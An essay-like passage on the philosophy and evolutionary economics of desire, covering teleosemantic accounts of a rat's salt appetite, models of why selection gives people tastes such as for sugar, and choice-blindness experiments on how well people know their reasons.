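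The definition of a selected function excludes the heart's thumping because thumping did not help anyone reproduce, but it can't exclude any step in this series. Selection would not have favoured the appetite if ancestral rats had walked to salt without swallowing it, or swallowed it without absorbing it. It also would not have favoured the appetite if balanced sodium had not helped rats survive, or if the survivors had bred no more than the others. So the question of what selection favoured the appetite for doing has seven true answers.

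These answers differ on whether a rat got what it wanted. For example, lithium chloride tastes much like table salt to a rat, but it contains no sodium and is poisonous.

| What happens to the salt-starved rat | If it wants to taste salt | If it wants sodium balance | If it wants offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks salt water, recovers and breeds | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Drinks lithium chloride and dies | Satisfied | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
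| Gets sodium through a stomach tube, recovers and breeds | Unsatisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Drinks salt water and recovers, but is sterile | Satisfied | Satisfied | Unsatisfied |

Papineau tries to choose among the effects by asking which is the desire's specific function. The heart helps circulate oxygen, but if no oxygen circulates, the fault may be in the lungs. The heart's specific function is to pump, because that is the most immediate effect biologists attribute to it when they divide the circulatory system into parts. Similarly, he thinks the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has done this even if the stomach fails to absorb the water. By this test, the rat's appetite is for swallowing salt. It is not for balance or offspring, because the gut, the kidneys or a lack of mates could prevent those without a fault in the appetite.

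This excludes the later effects, but the same reasoning threatens to exclude swallowing salt too. Suppose a sodium-starved rat walks to a place where it remembers finding salt, but somebody has taken the salt away. The rat fails because its memory is outdated, though its appetite worked properly. The appetite also worked properly in Robinson and Berridge's test, where it made the lever attractive but the rats got no salt. If the appetite's specific job is whatever it can do without help from the rest of the rat, that job is just to make signs of salt attractive. The rat's desire would then be satisfied as soon as the lever attracted it, which is absurd. Papineau can insist that the job extends as far as swallowing, but to justify stopping there he seems to need the idea that the rat wants salt, which the theory was supposed to explain.

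Paul Pietroski raises a related doubt with a thought experiment about simple creatures called kimu, whose predators, the snorf, hunt in a valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, and the snorf don't catch them. Pietroski thinks these kimu want to see something red. Millikan's theory implies that they want to be somewhere free of snorf, even though they may never have seen one and would join a crowd of snorf holding a red flag.

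Papineau replies that we are imagining kimu with general-purpose vision, which they could also use to find apples or avoid blood. He accepts that such vision would represent redness, but he sees nothing odd in saying that their sight represents safety if all it ever does is move them away from snorf. By the same reasoning, the rat's memory of saltiness represents a salty taste rather than a benefit to the body, because it made the rat avoid the lever one week and approach it the next. An appetite that works through such a memory is more plausibly directed at salt than at sodium balance.

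### Two other ways to identify the object

Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, complains that philosophers have neglected desires and assumed that some version of the standard account will work for them. He considers it deeply problematic to identify what a desire is for with an effect it has the function of producing. He claims that his alternative avoids the main problem and gives desires plausible and determinate objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his paper for doubts about whether Papineau's specific functions remove the indeterminacy.

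An adequate alternative has to exclude both ends of the series, the attractive lever and the offspring, without assuming that the rat wants salt. One possibility is to look at what an animal's brain can respond to, as Karen Neander did for perception. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and she held that its visual system represents just those features. It can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. If we extend her idea to appetites, the rat wants what its tongue can detect, and lithium chloride would satisfy that desire. This answer is determinate, but many people would say that lithium chloride fools the rat.

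Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) defines desire by its role in learning. In his theory, to want something is for the brain to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing the thing as present tends to produce a signal of the kind that strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. A desire usually moves us to act and causes pleasure, but neither effect is what makes it a desire. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna 2017) describes two dominant conceptions of desire, as a state that motivates and as a positive evaluation, and Schroeder's view differs from both.

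If dopamine carries the learning signal, as many neuroscientists believe, Schroeder's theory fits the rat's behavior well. The taste of salt lowers the activity of dopamine neurons in a rat with enough salt and raises it in a salt-starved one. On this theory, the starved rat acquires a desire for salt overnight, before learning anything in its new state, because its brain is now ready to treat salt as a reward. The theory also gives a reason to exclude balance and offspring from what the rat desires, since a rat probably can't represent either.

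Berridge and Robinson would object that dopamine makes cues attractive but doesn't drive learning. If they are right, the recordings don't show that the brain is treating salt as a reward in Schroeder's sense, and he would have to look for the learning signal elsewhere. His theory also assumes that the rat can represent salt. To explain what makes a brain state represent salt rather than a tingle on the tongue, he would need a theory of perception, and if that theory relies on selected functions, he would again face the problem of choosing among them.

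### A rat with no ancestors

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, a molecule-for-molecule copy of him forms. This Swampman would talk and act exactly as Davidson did, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the standard account he believes and wants nothing. A rat formed by chance as a copy of one of Robinson and Berridge's salt-starved rats would run to the salt lever and lap up brine, but the account implies that it would not want salt.

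Millikan and Neander accept this and argue that our intuitions about such cases are mistaken. We can imagine water with a different chemical composition, but nothing with a different composition would be water. Similarly, a Swampman with desires may be imaginable but impossible. Papineau, more cautiously, offers teleosemantics as a discovery about the animals that actually exist, all of which have a history of selection, so an imaginary animal can't refute it. He concedes that if a real Swampman turned up, the theory would be false.

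Schulte objects that admitting even the possibility of a Swampman with desires undermines the claim that desires reduce to selected states. This seems right, because if a creature with no evolutionary history could want salt, wanting salt can't consist in having such a history. Papineau also argues that biologists need evolutionary history to work out what the parts of a complex system do. But an animal's history could be an excellent clue to its desires without being part of what they are. We could predict the swamp rat's behaviour as easily as the real rat's, and by the same means.

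Other philosophers think a trait can have a function without having a past. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. The swamp rat's appetite could then be for salt from the start. Defining a trait's function by how it helps the organism maintain itself would also give the appetite a purpose. With either approach, we still have to choose among the seven effects, because swallowing salt, absorbing it and surviving would all benefit the swamp rat too.

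### Lineages and norms

Natural selection changes populations over generations, whereas desires belong to individuals. Some philosophers conclude that evolved purposes belong to lineages and can't explain the purposes of a single animal. A defender of evolutionary explanations can reply that individuals have many properties because of their ancestry. A woman is someone's granddaughter, for example, because of what other people did before she was born. Similarly, this rat's appetite can have a function because of what its ancestors' appetites did.

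Evolutionary history explains how a part of one rat can have a purpose, but not what makes that purpose the rat's own. The pupil of an eye also has a selected function, though the person doesn't guide its movement. There is more reason to attribute the appetite to the whole rat, because it affects where the rat walks and what it drinks and nibbles. But that difference lies in how the appetite works now, not in its evolutionary history, since the pupil was also selected for what it does.

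Another objection is that selection produces no standards. *The normativity problem* argues that anyone who specifies a function precisely enough to count some representations as mistaken must tacitly rely on human practices, especially giving beliefs and desires as reasons for actions. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that they need only a descriptive norm. A heart's failure to do what hearts were selected to do doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) also defend the approach, arguing that selected functions can explain how a representation can be true or false, and that such a theory need not distinguish between two descriptions of the same thing.

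Mann and Pain's second point deals with whether the rat wants salt or sodium chloride, which are the same substance, but it doesn't help with whether the rat wants salt or sodium balance, which are different. The objection is therefore too strong in general but has some force here. If a brain injury made a sodium-starved rat eat gravel instead of salt, its appetite would be failing compared with its ancestors' appetites, whatever people think about reasons. But when the rat drinks lithium chloride, we can't tell from this comparison whether its appetite has failed, because for its ancestors the taste and the sodium normally came together. We are inclined to say that the rat has made a mistake, perhaps because we know what we would want in its place.

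### Explaining this rat by its ancestors

In 1990, Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry introduced the term "phylogeny fallacy" for using evolutionary history to explain how an individual develops. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, argues that the standard account risks committing it. Selection may explain why salt appetites are common among rats, but not how genes, hormones and nerve growth produced one in this rat. Calling the appetite "inherited" or "innate" may give the impression that we already know how it developed.

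It would be a fallacy to offer an ultimate explanation of the appetite in place of a proximate one, but Millikan and Papineau can reply that they are only explaining what the appetite is for.

Rama's main criticism is harder to answer. He thinks a theory of representation must identify something about how an individual human being works now that is missing in a stone. A history of selection isn't enough, because kidneys have one too but have no desires. He suspects that defenders of the standard account make up for this by appealing to inherited information, which would commit the fallacy after all. He would replace histories of selection with histories of how developmental mechanisms changed, step by step, along a line of descent.

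A theory of how desires work could fill the gap more directly. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks when a state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome and when it is just a trigger. The heart's contractions, for example, make the blood deliver oxygen without representing that outcome. Ward holds that a state represents an outcome only if it helps bring it about in a way that isn't tied to any particular behaviour. The sodium appetite plausibly passes this test, since it can make a rat approach a place, drink brine or swallow a bitter liquid, all of which would tend to get it salt outside the laboratory. A motor neuron that makes one muscle contract fails. The test concerns how the appetite works now, so the swamp rat's appetite would pass too.

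### Whether selection ends the regress

If an interpreter or a designer gave the appetite its purpose, we would still have to explain their goals, but natural selection has no goals to explain. Papineau makes a similar point about meaning. If interpreting a signal meant having a further thought about it, that thought would need interpreting in turn, but a monkey that looks up when it hears an eagle call has already interpreted the call by acting. We can explain what "for" means in "the appetite is for getting salt" without mentioning anything that has a mind or a goal, by describing what earlier appetites caused and how those effects led to more such appetites.

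Explaining purposes by selection ends the regress, but it doesn't fully explain wanting. We still need something like Ward's test to distinguish an appetite from a kidney. We also need something besides selection to decide whether the rat wants salt or sodium balance.

The drawback is that the purpose of an appetite then depends on the past, and philosophers disagree about which part of the past counts. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but nobody thinks their flippers are for flying, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a function. Laboratory rats have had plenty of sodium for many generations, and Robinson and Berridge describe a shortage as completely new to them. If selection has done nothing recently to maintain their appetite for salt, it may no longer be for anything, like the vestigial wings of an emu. We could avoid this result by counting a longer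 stretch of the past, but we can't work out how long from the rats' behaviour, because the starved rats would have grasped and nibbled the lever just as eagerly whichever period we chose.

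## The taste for sugar: why people want things other than descendants

A rat that is short of salt can't want salt for the sake of its offspring, because it doesn't know that salt affects how many it will have. A woman may know that sugar supplies the energy she needs to bear and feed children, and that a liking for sweet food spread among her ancestors because it helped them reproduce. But she wants a ripe peach because it is sweet, and would want it just as much if she had decided never to have children.

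People readily give up expected offspring to have more of other things, as Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. This puzzles economists, who usually assume that people are good at choosing means to their ends. Selection favours whatever leads to more surviving descendants, so it might have favoured people whose only desire was to have as many descendants as possible, and who ate peaches only when they worked out that peaches would help.

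### Ten thousand children per food

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, answers that nobody has enough children to learn from. Suppose that 52 per cent of children survive if they grow up on one food and 50 per cent if they grow up on another. A standard formula gives the number of trials a parent would need with each food to detect the difference:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

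Here d is the difference between the foods divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. The number 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. A child either survives or doesn't, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. For a difference in survival of 0.02, d is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and n is about 9,800 children per food. If the foods also differ in sweetness by half a standard deviation, d is 0.5, and the parent can tell which is sweeter after about 63 tastes of each.

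A mother might settle for weaker evidence. She could raise five children on each food and stick with the one on which more survived, tossing a coin if there was a tie. She would choose the better food about 52.5 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance.

She can easily detect sweetness, but she can't tell from sweetness alone which food is better for children. It is a useful guide only because sweet foods generally helped her ancestors, so those who liked them left more descendants. On Robson's account, her liking for sweetness lets her rely on the experience of a great many people instead of just her own.

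Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use a small example to show how people who must learn which option yields more children can end up with fewer than people born preferring it. Option A gives a person one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. Someone who tries each option once and then commits to whichever gave more children, tossing a coin after a tie, commits to A two-thirds of the time. After committing, she can expect 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 children, or about 1.56. Someone born with a preference for A can expect 5/3, or about 1.67. If every generation had to learn again, the people with the inborn preference would have about twice as many descendants after ten generations.

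This explains why selection might favour inborn likings, but an inborn habit of choosing A would work equally well. The economists argue that likings are better because local conditions change too quickly for selection to fix the right behaviour. The best place to find fruit may change from year to year, while sweet fruit stays nutritious for thousands of generations. An inborn liking for fruit lets people use what they know about where it grows.

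Robson compares this to a chess program that can't calculate to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it finds, partly by counting the pieces left. A bishop is only a means to winning, but a program that gives it a score of its own plays better than one that tries to trace every line to checkmate. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson proves a related result for a person who must choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. If her utility reflects the rate at which each outcome produces expected offspring, she can do as well as selection could make her do by following a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities.

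Economists often describe the arrangement with a metaphor in which nature owns a firm and the individual manages it. Nobody actually fills the owner's role, but in the metaphor the owner sets the pay and leaves the decisions to the manager, because the manager knows more about the daily business.

### A desire that corrects a mistake

Robson's parent can't tell how food affects her children, but most people have some idea of what food does for them. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask when such people would still benefit from wanting food for itself.

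In their model, a man can eat some food or leave it. He survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if he eats and q if he doesn't. He doesn't know p or q, but he notices signs of each, such as a jealous rival near the food or a drought that makes it risky to go without. He uses the same rule to turn every sign into an estimate, although some signs are more reliable than others. This assumption is crucial because if selection could give him the right rule for every kind of sign, the only desire he would need is for success.

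Success is worth 1 to him and failure 0, and eating is worth an extra y whatever follows. He eats if

y + (his estimate of p − his estimate of q) > 0.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that selection favours the value of y for which

the average true value of p − q is 0 when his estimate of p − q is −y.

He should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. If the options are equally good on average whenever he thinks they are, the best y is 0, and he needs no desire for food itself, however much good food does him. The best strength for the desire therefore depends only on the mistakes he makes about food when the decision is close.

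Suppose p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the man always judges it correctly. His chance without the food is always 1/3, but he doesn't know this, and his estimate of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When he thinks the options are equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6 on average. More generally, when he estimates the difference as t, the true difference averages 1/6 + t/2. This is zero when t is −1/3, so the best y is 1/3.

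Without a desire for food, this man survives 50 per cent of the time. With a desire of the best strength, he survives 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for a man who knows the true value of q. The desire helps him more often than it harms him, but it does sometimes harm him. If p is 0.1 and he guesses that q is 0.4, he would rightly have left the food alone, but the extra 1/3 makes him eat it. Mohlin and Rigos (2024), in *Preferences as Heuristics*, describe a similar balance, in which a stronger preference for an action makes people less likely to miss it when it would help but more likely to take it when it wouldn't.

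The man in this example is too optimistic about going without food, since he guesses 1/2 on average when the truth is 1/3. But a person may need a correction even if his estimates are right on average. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, both options give a 25 per cent chance of success on average, and the person's estimates also average 25 per cent. But low values of p are much more common than high ones, and when the two options look equal to him, p averages only about 18 per cent. Selection would then favour a slight dislike of the action.

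The less a person's beliefs reveal about the true situation, the stronger the desire has to be. Suppose the true difference averages a + b × t, where t is again his estimate. The best y is then a/b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, y is 0.2, and he can overrule the desire when he has a good reason. If b is only 0.05, y is 2. He then acts on the desire whatever he believes, because his estimates of two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't stop themselves from blinking for more than a few seconds, since they rarely have reliable evidence that not blinking would be a good idea.

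### The cashews on the table

The same model could explain temptation. A hunter can often judge how dangerous a trip would be, because he has watched the herds and the weather. He is much worse at judging whether he can safely refuse meat in front of him, because a famine could come next year even after years of plenty. Selection should therefore make him rely more on his own judgement when deciding whether to hunt than when deciding whether to eat.

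Suppose the best extra value for meat is 0.1 when he has to hunt for it and 0.3 when it is within reach. A single liking for meat can't have both strengths. But if eating meat is worth 0.1 to him, and leaving meat that he can see and smell is worth −0.2, then eating it is worth 0.3 more than leaving it when the meat is there. When it isn't, only the 0.1 affects his decision to hunt.

A man with these desires would rather not see the meat than see it and refuse it. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people find it easy to leave cashews in the pantry but hard to leave them in a bowl on the table. It also explains why someone would put the bowl away even though he is sure he could resist the cashews.

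The explanation is ingenious, but it works only if the hunter's judgements about trips were more reliable than his judgements about stored or available food, and nobody can now measure either. The sight of food might also tempt people because the brain learns to make cues for food attractive. This proximate explanation is compatible with Samuelson and Swinkels's ultimate one, but it would also be true if the cashew effect were a useless by-product of how brains learn.

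### How ignorance strengthens a desire

Rayo and Robson argue that how strongly people want something should depend on how much they already know, as well as on how much that thing helped their ancestors reproduce.

They divide the relevant information into two kinds. One concerns conditions that stayed the same for many generations, such as the value of fatty food, and has shaped people's desires. The other, such as where the prey is today, is available only to the individual. They prove that, under certain assumptions, people will use both kinds of information as well as possible if their utility is their number of offspring plus a separate term for their actions.

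For example, suppose a woman decides how much sugar to eat each day, and her expected number of offspring falls with the square of her distance from the best amount. Her ancestors' experience favours 60 grams, and her own evidence favours 30. If λ is the ancestors' share of the total precision (the inverse of the variance), the best she can do is eat 60λ + 30(1 − λ) grams. She will choose this amount if she maximises

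offspring − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (grams eaten − 60)²,

judging the offspring by her own evidence alone. The second term is her desire for sugar.

| Ancestors' share of the precision (λ) | Weight of the desire | Sugar she eats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 37.5 g |
| 0.5 | 1 | 45 g |
| 0.75 | 3 | 52.5 g |

Sugar has the same effect on her offspring in all three rows, but her desire for it is stronger the less she knows about that effect compared with what her ancestors' experience would show. The size of the effect matters too, because if every error meant twice as many offspring lost, both terms would double.

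The woman in the middle row eats 45 grams, which is what someone who knew both her evidence and her ancestors' would advise. Judged by her own evidence alone, her expected number of offspring would be higher if she ate 30. So a person who seems to value food above descendants may be doing what is best for her descendants without knowing it.

Rayo and Robson illustrate the result with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a polar bear, so an inborn fear of large animals with fangs serves people well. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and they can see how deep and fast it is. Experiments on monkeys fit this idea fairly well. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but they readily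 learn it by watching another monkey act afraid of one. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way.

### Happier in California

People also want things that please them less than they expected. Many Americans think they would be happier in California because of the weather, but surveys find that Californians are no happier than other people. Robson and Samuelson argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (2011) that selection could favour such mistakes.

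They assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of pleasure and that people often fail to notice small differences in it. Suppose a farmer's pleasure runs from 0 to 10, he can't reliably detect a difference of less than half a point, and his harvest can be anything from 0 to 100 baskets. If the scale covers all possible harvests evenly, each point corresponds to 10 baskets, so he can't reliably choose the better of two ways of planting if their harvests differ by less than 5 baskets.

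Now suppose he can live in a valley, where he would harvest 60 to 80 baskets, or on a hill, where he would harvest 20 to 40. Once he has moved to the valley, he would choose better if his whole range of pleasure covered only the harvests possible there, because a point would then correspond to two baskets and he could detect a difference of one basket. The same adjustment would help him if he stayed on the hill.

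But then 70 baskets in the valley and 30 on the hill would both give him 5 points. If he foresaw this, he would have no reason to move. Selection would therefore favour a farmer whose pleasure adjusts only after he has chosen where to live. He would choose by the original scale, expecting 7 points in the valley and 3 on the hill, and so overestimate how happy the valley would make him and how unhappy the hill would.

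Robson and Samuelson's model depends on treating pleasure as a physical quantity with upper and lower limits. If utility were only a way of describing choices, it would have no such limits and the problem would not arise. The evidence about California is also less clear than it looks, because Californians may have come to use "very happy" for a higher level of happiness than people elsewhere do.

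### Rewards for opening boxes

These ideas are easier to test in a simulation, where researchers know exactly what increases fitness. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg separated fitness, a score for an agent's whole life, from reward, the signal the agent learned from during that life. They then searched many possible rewards for the one that led to the highest average fitness.

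In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. The boxes changed places between lives, so no fixed route could work in all of them. In one version, the boxes held no food during the first half of the agent's life. An agent rewarded only for eating learned nothing useful in that time. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes, so the agent was already good at opening them when the food appeared.

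An observer who saw only the first half of such a life might say that the agent opened boxes for fun. The result supports the economists' general claim that the best goal for a learner to pursue can differ from what determines its fitness. The difference arises because the learner has a limited life and a limited ability to learn. If it had much more time after the food appeared, the extra reward would matter much less. But the researchers chose the grid, the learning method and the possible rewards, so the experiment can't show that human desires arose this way.

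### Cheap sugar and contraception

Modern life provides a test of whether people want sugar only as a means to health or children. Suppose the woman in the middle row of the table moves to a rich city, where her doctor convinces her that 30 grams a day is best and that her ancestors' 60 grams would now harm her. If sugar were only a means, she would eat 30 grams. But with her inherited desire, she eats 45, and she may wish she didn't.

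Many people are in this position, which is good evidence that their desire for sugar doesn't depend on beliefs about its effects. But it is weak evidence for any one of these models, because every theory in which selection gave people a fixed liking for sugar predicts it. Samuelson and Swinkels say that abundant food explains why many people struggle not to overeat, but not why things with no obvious evolutionary value affect utility.

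Contraception separates desire from fitness even more sharply, since it lets couples satisfy a desire for sex without having the children that are sex's main contribution to fitness. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex and cared for the babies that followed would have had descendants without wanting descendants as such. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point about courtship: people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it need not enjoy courtship for itself.

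A later version of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2013) also applies its model to the demographic transition, in which birth rates fell as incomes rose. This is a less convincing case of mismatch, because parents who have two children and educate them well might in some conditions have as many grandchildren as parents who have six. People may also copy the family size that is popular around them. Contraception is clearer evidence, because someone who deliberately has no children, and has no relatives to help, isn't pursuing descendants in a more effective way.

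Rayo and Robson's formula still includes offspring, even though many people want none. But they note that offspring depend on what a person does and on the state of the world, so the same utility can be written in terms of those alone. Their model therefore doesn't require anyone to have the idea of offspring.

### Wanting what only a learned concept can identify

Alexander Turner offers a different reason why selection didn't give people a single desire for descendants. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he argues that genes can't directly specify a desire for anything people can identify only through a learned concept.

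Genes can produce a desire for sweetness by building receptors on the tongue and connecting them to the parts of the brain that respond to reward. But a child has no concept of death, or of a great-grandchild, until she has learned a good deal about the world. The circuits that represent great-grandchildren in her brain depend on her experience and will differ from those in her sister's. Her genes were fixed before she learned any of this, so they can't contain directions for finding those circuits and connecting them to reward. If Turner is right, a desire for descendants as such was never available for selection to favor.

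Samuelson and Swinkels rely on the related idea that random mutations can easily make people's sexual urges stronger or weaker, but can't easily give them the knowledge that a single sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth. Turner's argument goes further, because their model still lets the man value success itself, which he would need some way of recognising.

One reply is that genes can use the senses to influence desires that involve learned concepts. Rats don't inherit a concept of a metal lever, but the salt-starved rats wanted the lever they had learned to associate with a salty taste. Similarly, a baby's face and smell might make a mother care about her child, and she can then come to care about the child's future, which she can't see or smell. Turner accepts that genes can work indirectly like this and denies only that they specify the final desire directly.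 But selection can still favour genes for an indirect route if it reliably leads to the same desire.

The argument also depends on learned concepts ending up in unpredictable places in the brain, which they don't always do. Literate people recognise written words in roughly the same part of the brain, although humans didn't evolve to read. Similar brains that learn similar things may organise them in similar ways, and genes could in principle make use of that. But a region the size of a fingertip contains millions of neurons, and a connection to the whole region would not pick out one concept. Turner's argument is therefore strong against an inborn desire for great-grandchildren and weaker against desires that have a reliable sensory cue, such as the desire to be near one's baby.

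### Stories that fit any desire

People often complain that someone can invent an evolutionary explanation for any behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels's formula shows how serious this problem can be, because it sets the best strength for a desire at a/b, and neither number is known for any real ancestor. If people love sugar, we can suppose that their ancestors underestimated its benefits when the decision was close, and if they disliked it, we could suppose the opposite. Inferring desires from behaviour has a similar problem, because any set of values fits the behaviour if we assume a suitable planner.

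Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, directs this complaint at Robson. Robson models precise problems, such as a repeated choice between two gambles, but offers no evidence that early humans faced anything like them. He also compares people who choose flexibly with automata whose genes determine each choice, without evidence that the two ever competed. Vromen thinks a third kind of creature is more likely, one in which evolved mechanisms for particular tasks bias learning and decision-making.

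Robson answers the general complaint by arguing that models should be general and complete, which makes them less like stories invented for one case. This helps only if a model also predicts something its author didn't build into it. Robson and Robalino describe a prediction about risk that seems to pass this test. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each child has one parent, and each person is equally likely to have one or three surviving children. If the risks are independent, a large population doubles in each generation and is four times as large after two. If everyone shares the same luck, a good generation and a bad one together multiply the population by only 3 × 1 = 3. Selection should therefore make people dislike shared risks more than independent ones, even when each person's own chances are the same.

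Experiments by Oprea and Robalino in 2024 found that people treat the two kinds of risk differently. Economists don't seem to have proposed this difference before the evolutionary model suggested it, so the finding supports the model more than a fact everyone already knew would. But the subjects shared their risks only with the others in the laboratory, while the model is about risks that a whole population shares. They might also have disliked shared losses for an ordinary reason, such as that when everyone nearby loses, nobody can help.

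Work of this kind now covers much more than food. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026), which Cambridge University Press announced for the end of September 2026, has chapters on impatience, risk, and utility that adapts to circumstances. According to the publisher's description, economists still have no consensus on what people's preferences are like, despite many experiments.

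### When fitness can stand in for utility

Some philosophers and economists treat fitness and utility as nearly the same quantity and use results about one to learn about the other. For example, since a strategy with variable outcomes often has lower fitness, they infer that people should dislike risk. In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) argues that such inferences work only in special cases.

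Schulz separates two claims about fitness and utility. The first is that they often rank options in the same order, because animals that want what is good for them tend to leave more offspring. He accepts this for some cases, but notes that in a cultural species like ours, people may also come to want things because they are popular. The second is that biologists and economists use the two quantities in the same way. Schulz thinks this is mistaken, though it looks obvious because organisms with the highest fitness spread and people choose the option with the highest utility.

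The argument compares two ways of making an organism and its surroundings fit each other better. Prairie dogs that live with extreme temperatures can dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier. Biologists can compare how many offspring prairie dogs have with and without tunnels, and if they have more with tunnels, digging should spread. A man who takes sugar in his tea but can no longer afford it could change his situation by earning more, or change his preferences by learning to like tea without sugar.

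We cannot use standard economic theory to determine whether he would gain utility by changing his preferences, because the utility numbers only represent his preferences at one time. Suppose his favourite drink has a utility of 10 before the change and 8 after it. We could multiply all the later utilities by 100, turning the 8 into 800, without changing anything he would choose. We can, however, count the prairie dogs' offspring in the same units before and after.

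Economists can make the numbers comparable by adding a rule, such as giving his favourite option a utility of 1 and his least favourite a utility of 0 at both times. Schulz thinks such rules are reasonable only in some cases. If utility measures a physical quantity such as pleasure, as Robson and Samuelson suppose, that quantity could supply a common unit. Otherwise, we can use fitness to explain why a person ranks sweet food above bitter food, but not to decide whether he would be better off with a different ranking.

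### What the models take for granted

The economist Gary Becker tried to explain people's basic preferences as the result of their own rational choices. Vromen objects that those choices would depend on earlier preferences, which would also need explaining. Explanations like Robson's avoid this regress because they don't involve anyone choosing a utility function.

But Vromen also complains that Robson assumes the utility function he set out to explain. Robson says that preferences evolved before a high degree of rationality, yet the people in his two-gamble model must try both options in turn and remember the running difference between their payoffs. Vromen suggests that early humans more plausibly repeated a choice that satisfied them and switched after one that didn't. If one option satisfied them 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, they would keep switching forever and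 choose the better option only 60 per cent of the time, even with the right utility function. So he thinks Robson has explained why intelligence is valuable to creatures that already have utilities, rather than how utilities arose.

This is a fair criticism of the claim to explain why utility functions exist at all. It is weaker against the explanation of the taste for sugar. If we already know that an animal compares its options by some internal value, we can reasonably ask why sweetness affects that value directly, and the small number of offspring is a good answer.

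This answer still doesn't explain what wanting is. Robson and Robalino distinguish three ideas of utility: a mere description of choices, brain activity that drives choices, and pleasure. They favour the second, but their argument about offspring doesn't settle whether desires are states in the head. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the number y represents whatever makes a man eat in more situations than he otherwise would. The mathematics would be the same whether y stood for a pleasure, a craving he didn't enjoy, or a reflex that made him swallow.

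## Choices people did not make: how far desires can be known by their owners

A man who has just eaten a bowl of cashews can usually tell us that he wanted them, and he will give a reason if asked. The economists' models don't depend on whether that reason is the true one. Psychologists have found ways to check such reasons, and their results suggest that people can be wrong about why they chose something without suspecting it.

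### The switched photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. Some people had two seconds to look, some had five, and others could take as long as they liked. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both face down and slid the rejected face across the table, hiding the switch with his sleeve. The participant picked it up and explained why she had chosen it.

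Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter made a mistake. The other 118 noticed 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Johansson and colleagues also counted every switch that participants identified afterwards, which brought the total to no more than 26 per cent. Participants with unlimited time noticed more switches, but those who saw very different faces noticed no more than those who saw similar ones. The experimenters also described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84 per cent of them said that they would have spotted it.

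The explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those people gave for faces they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman and received a dark-haired one cited dark hair as the reason. Others described the original choice, for instance praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Many comments, such as that she had a nice face, would have fitted either woman.

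Nobody could have picked a blonde because of her dark hair, so at least some participants made up their reasons after looking at the photograph in their hands. Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that people usually make up their reasons, even when they haven't been tricked. The similarity between the explanations of tricked and untricked participants doesn't establish this, because a true explanation can sound like an invented one.

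### Four identical pairs of stockings

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this effect choice blindness and presents it as a way to continue the work of the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes how Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked.

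Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what makes people like things. In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Only some versions described the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than these predictions.

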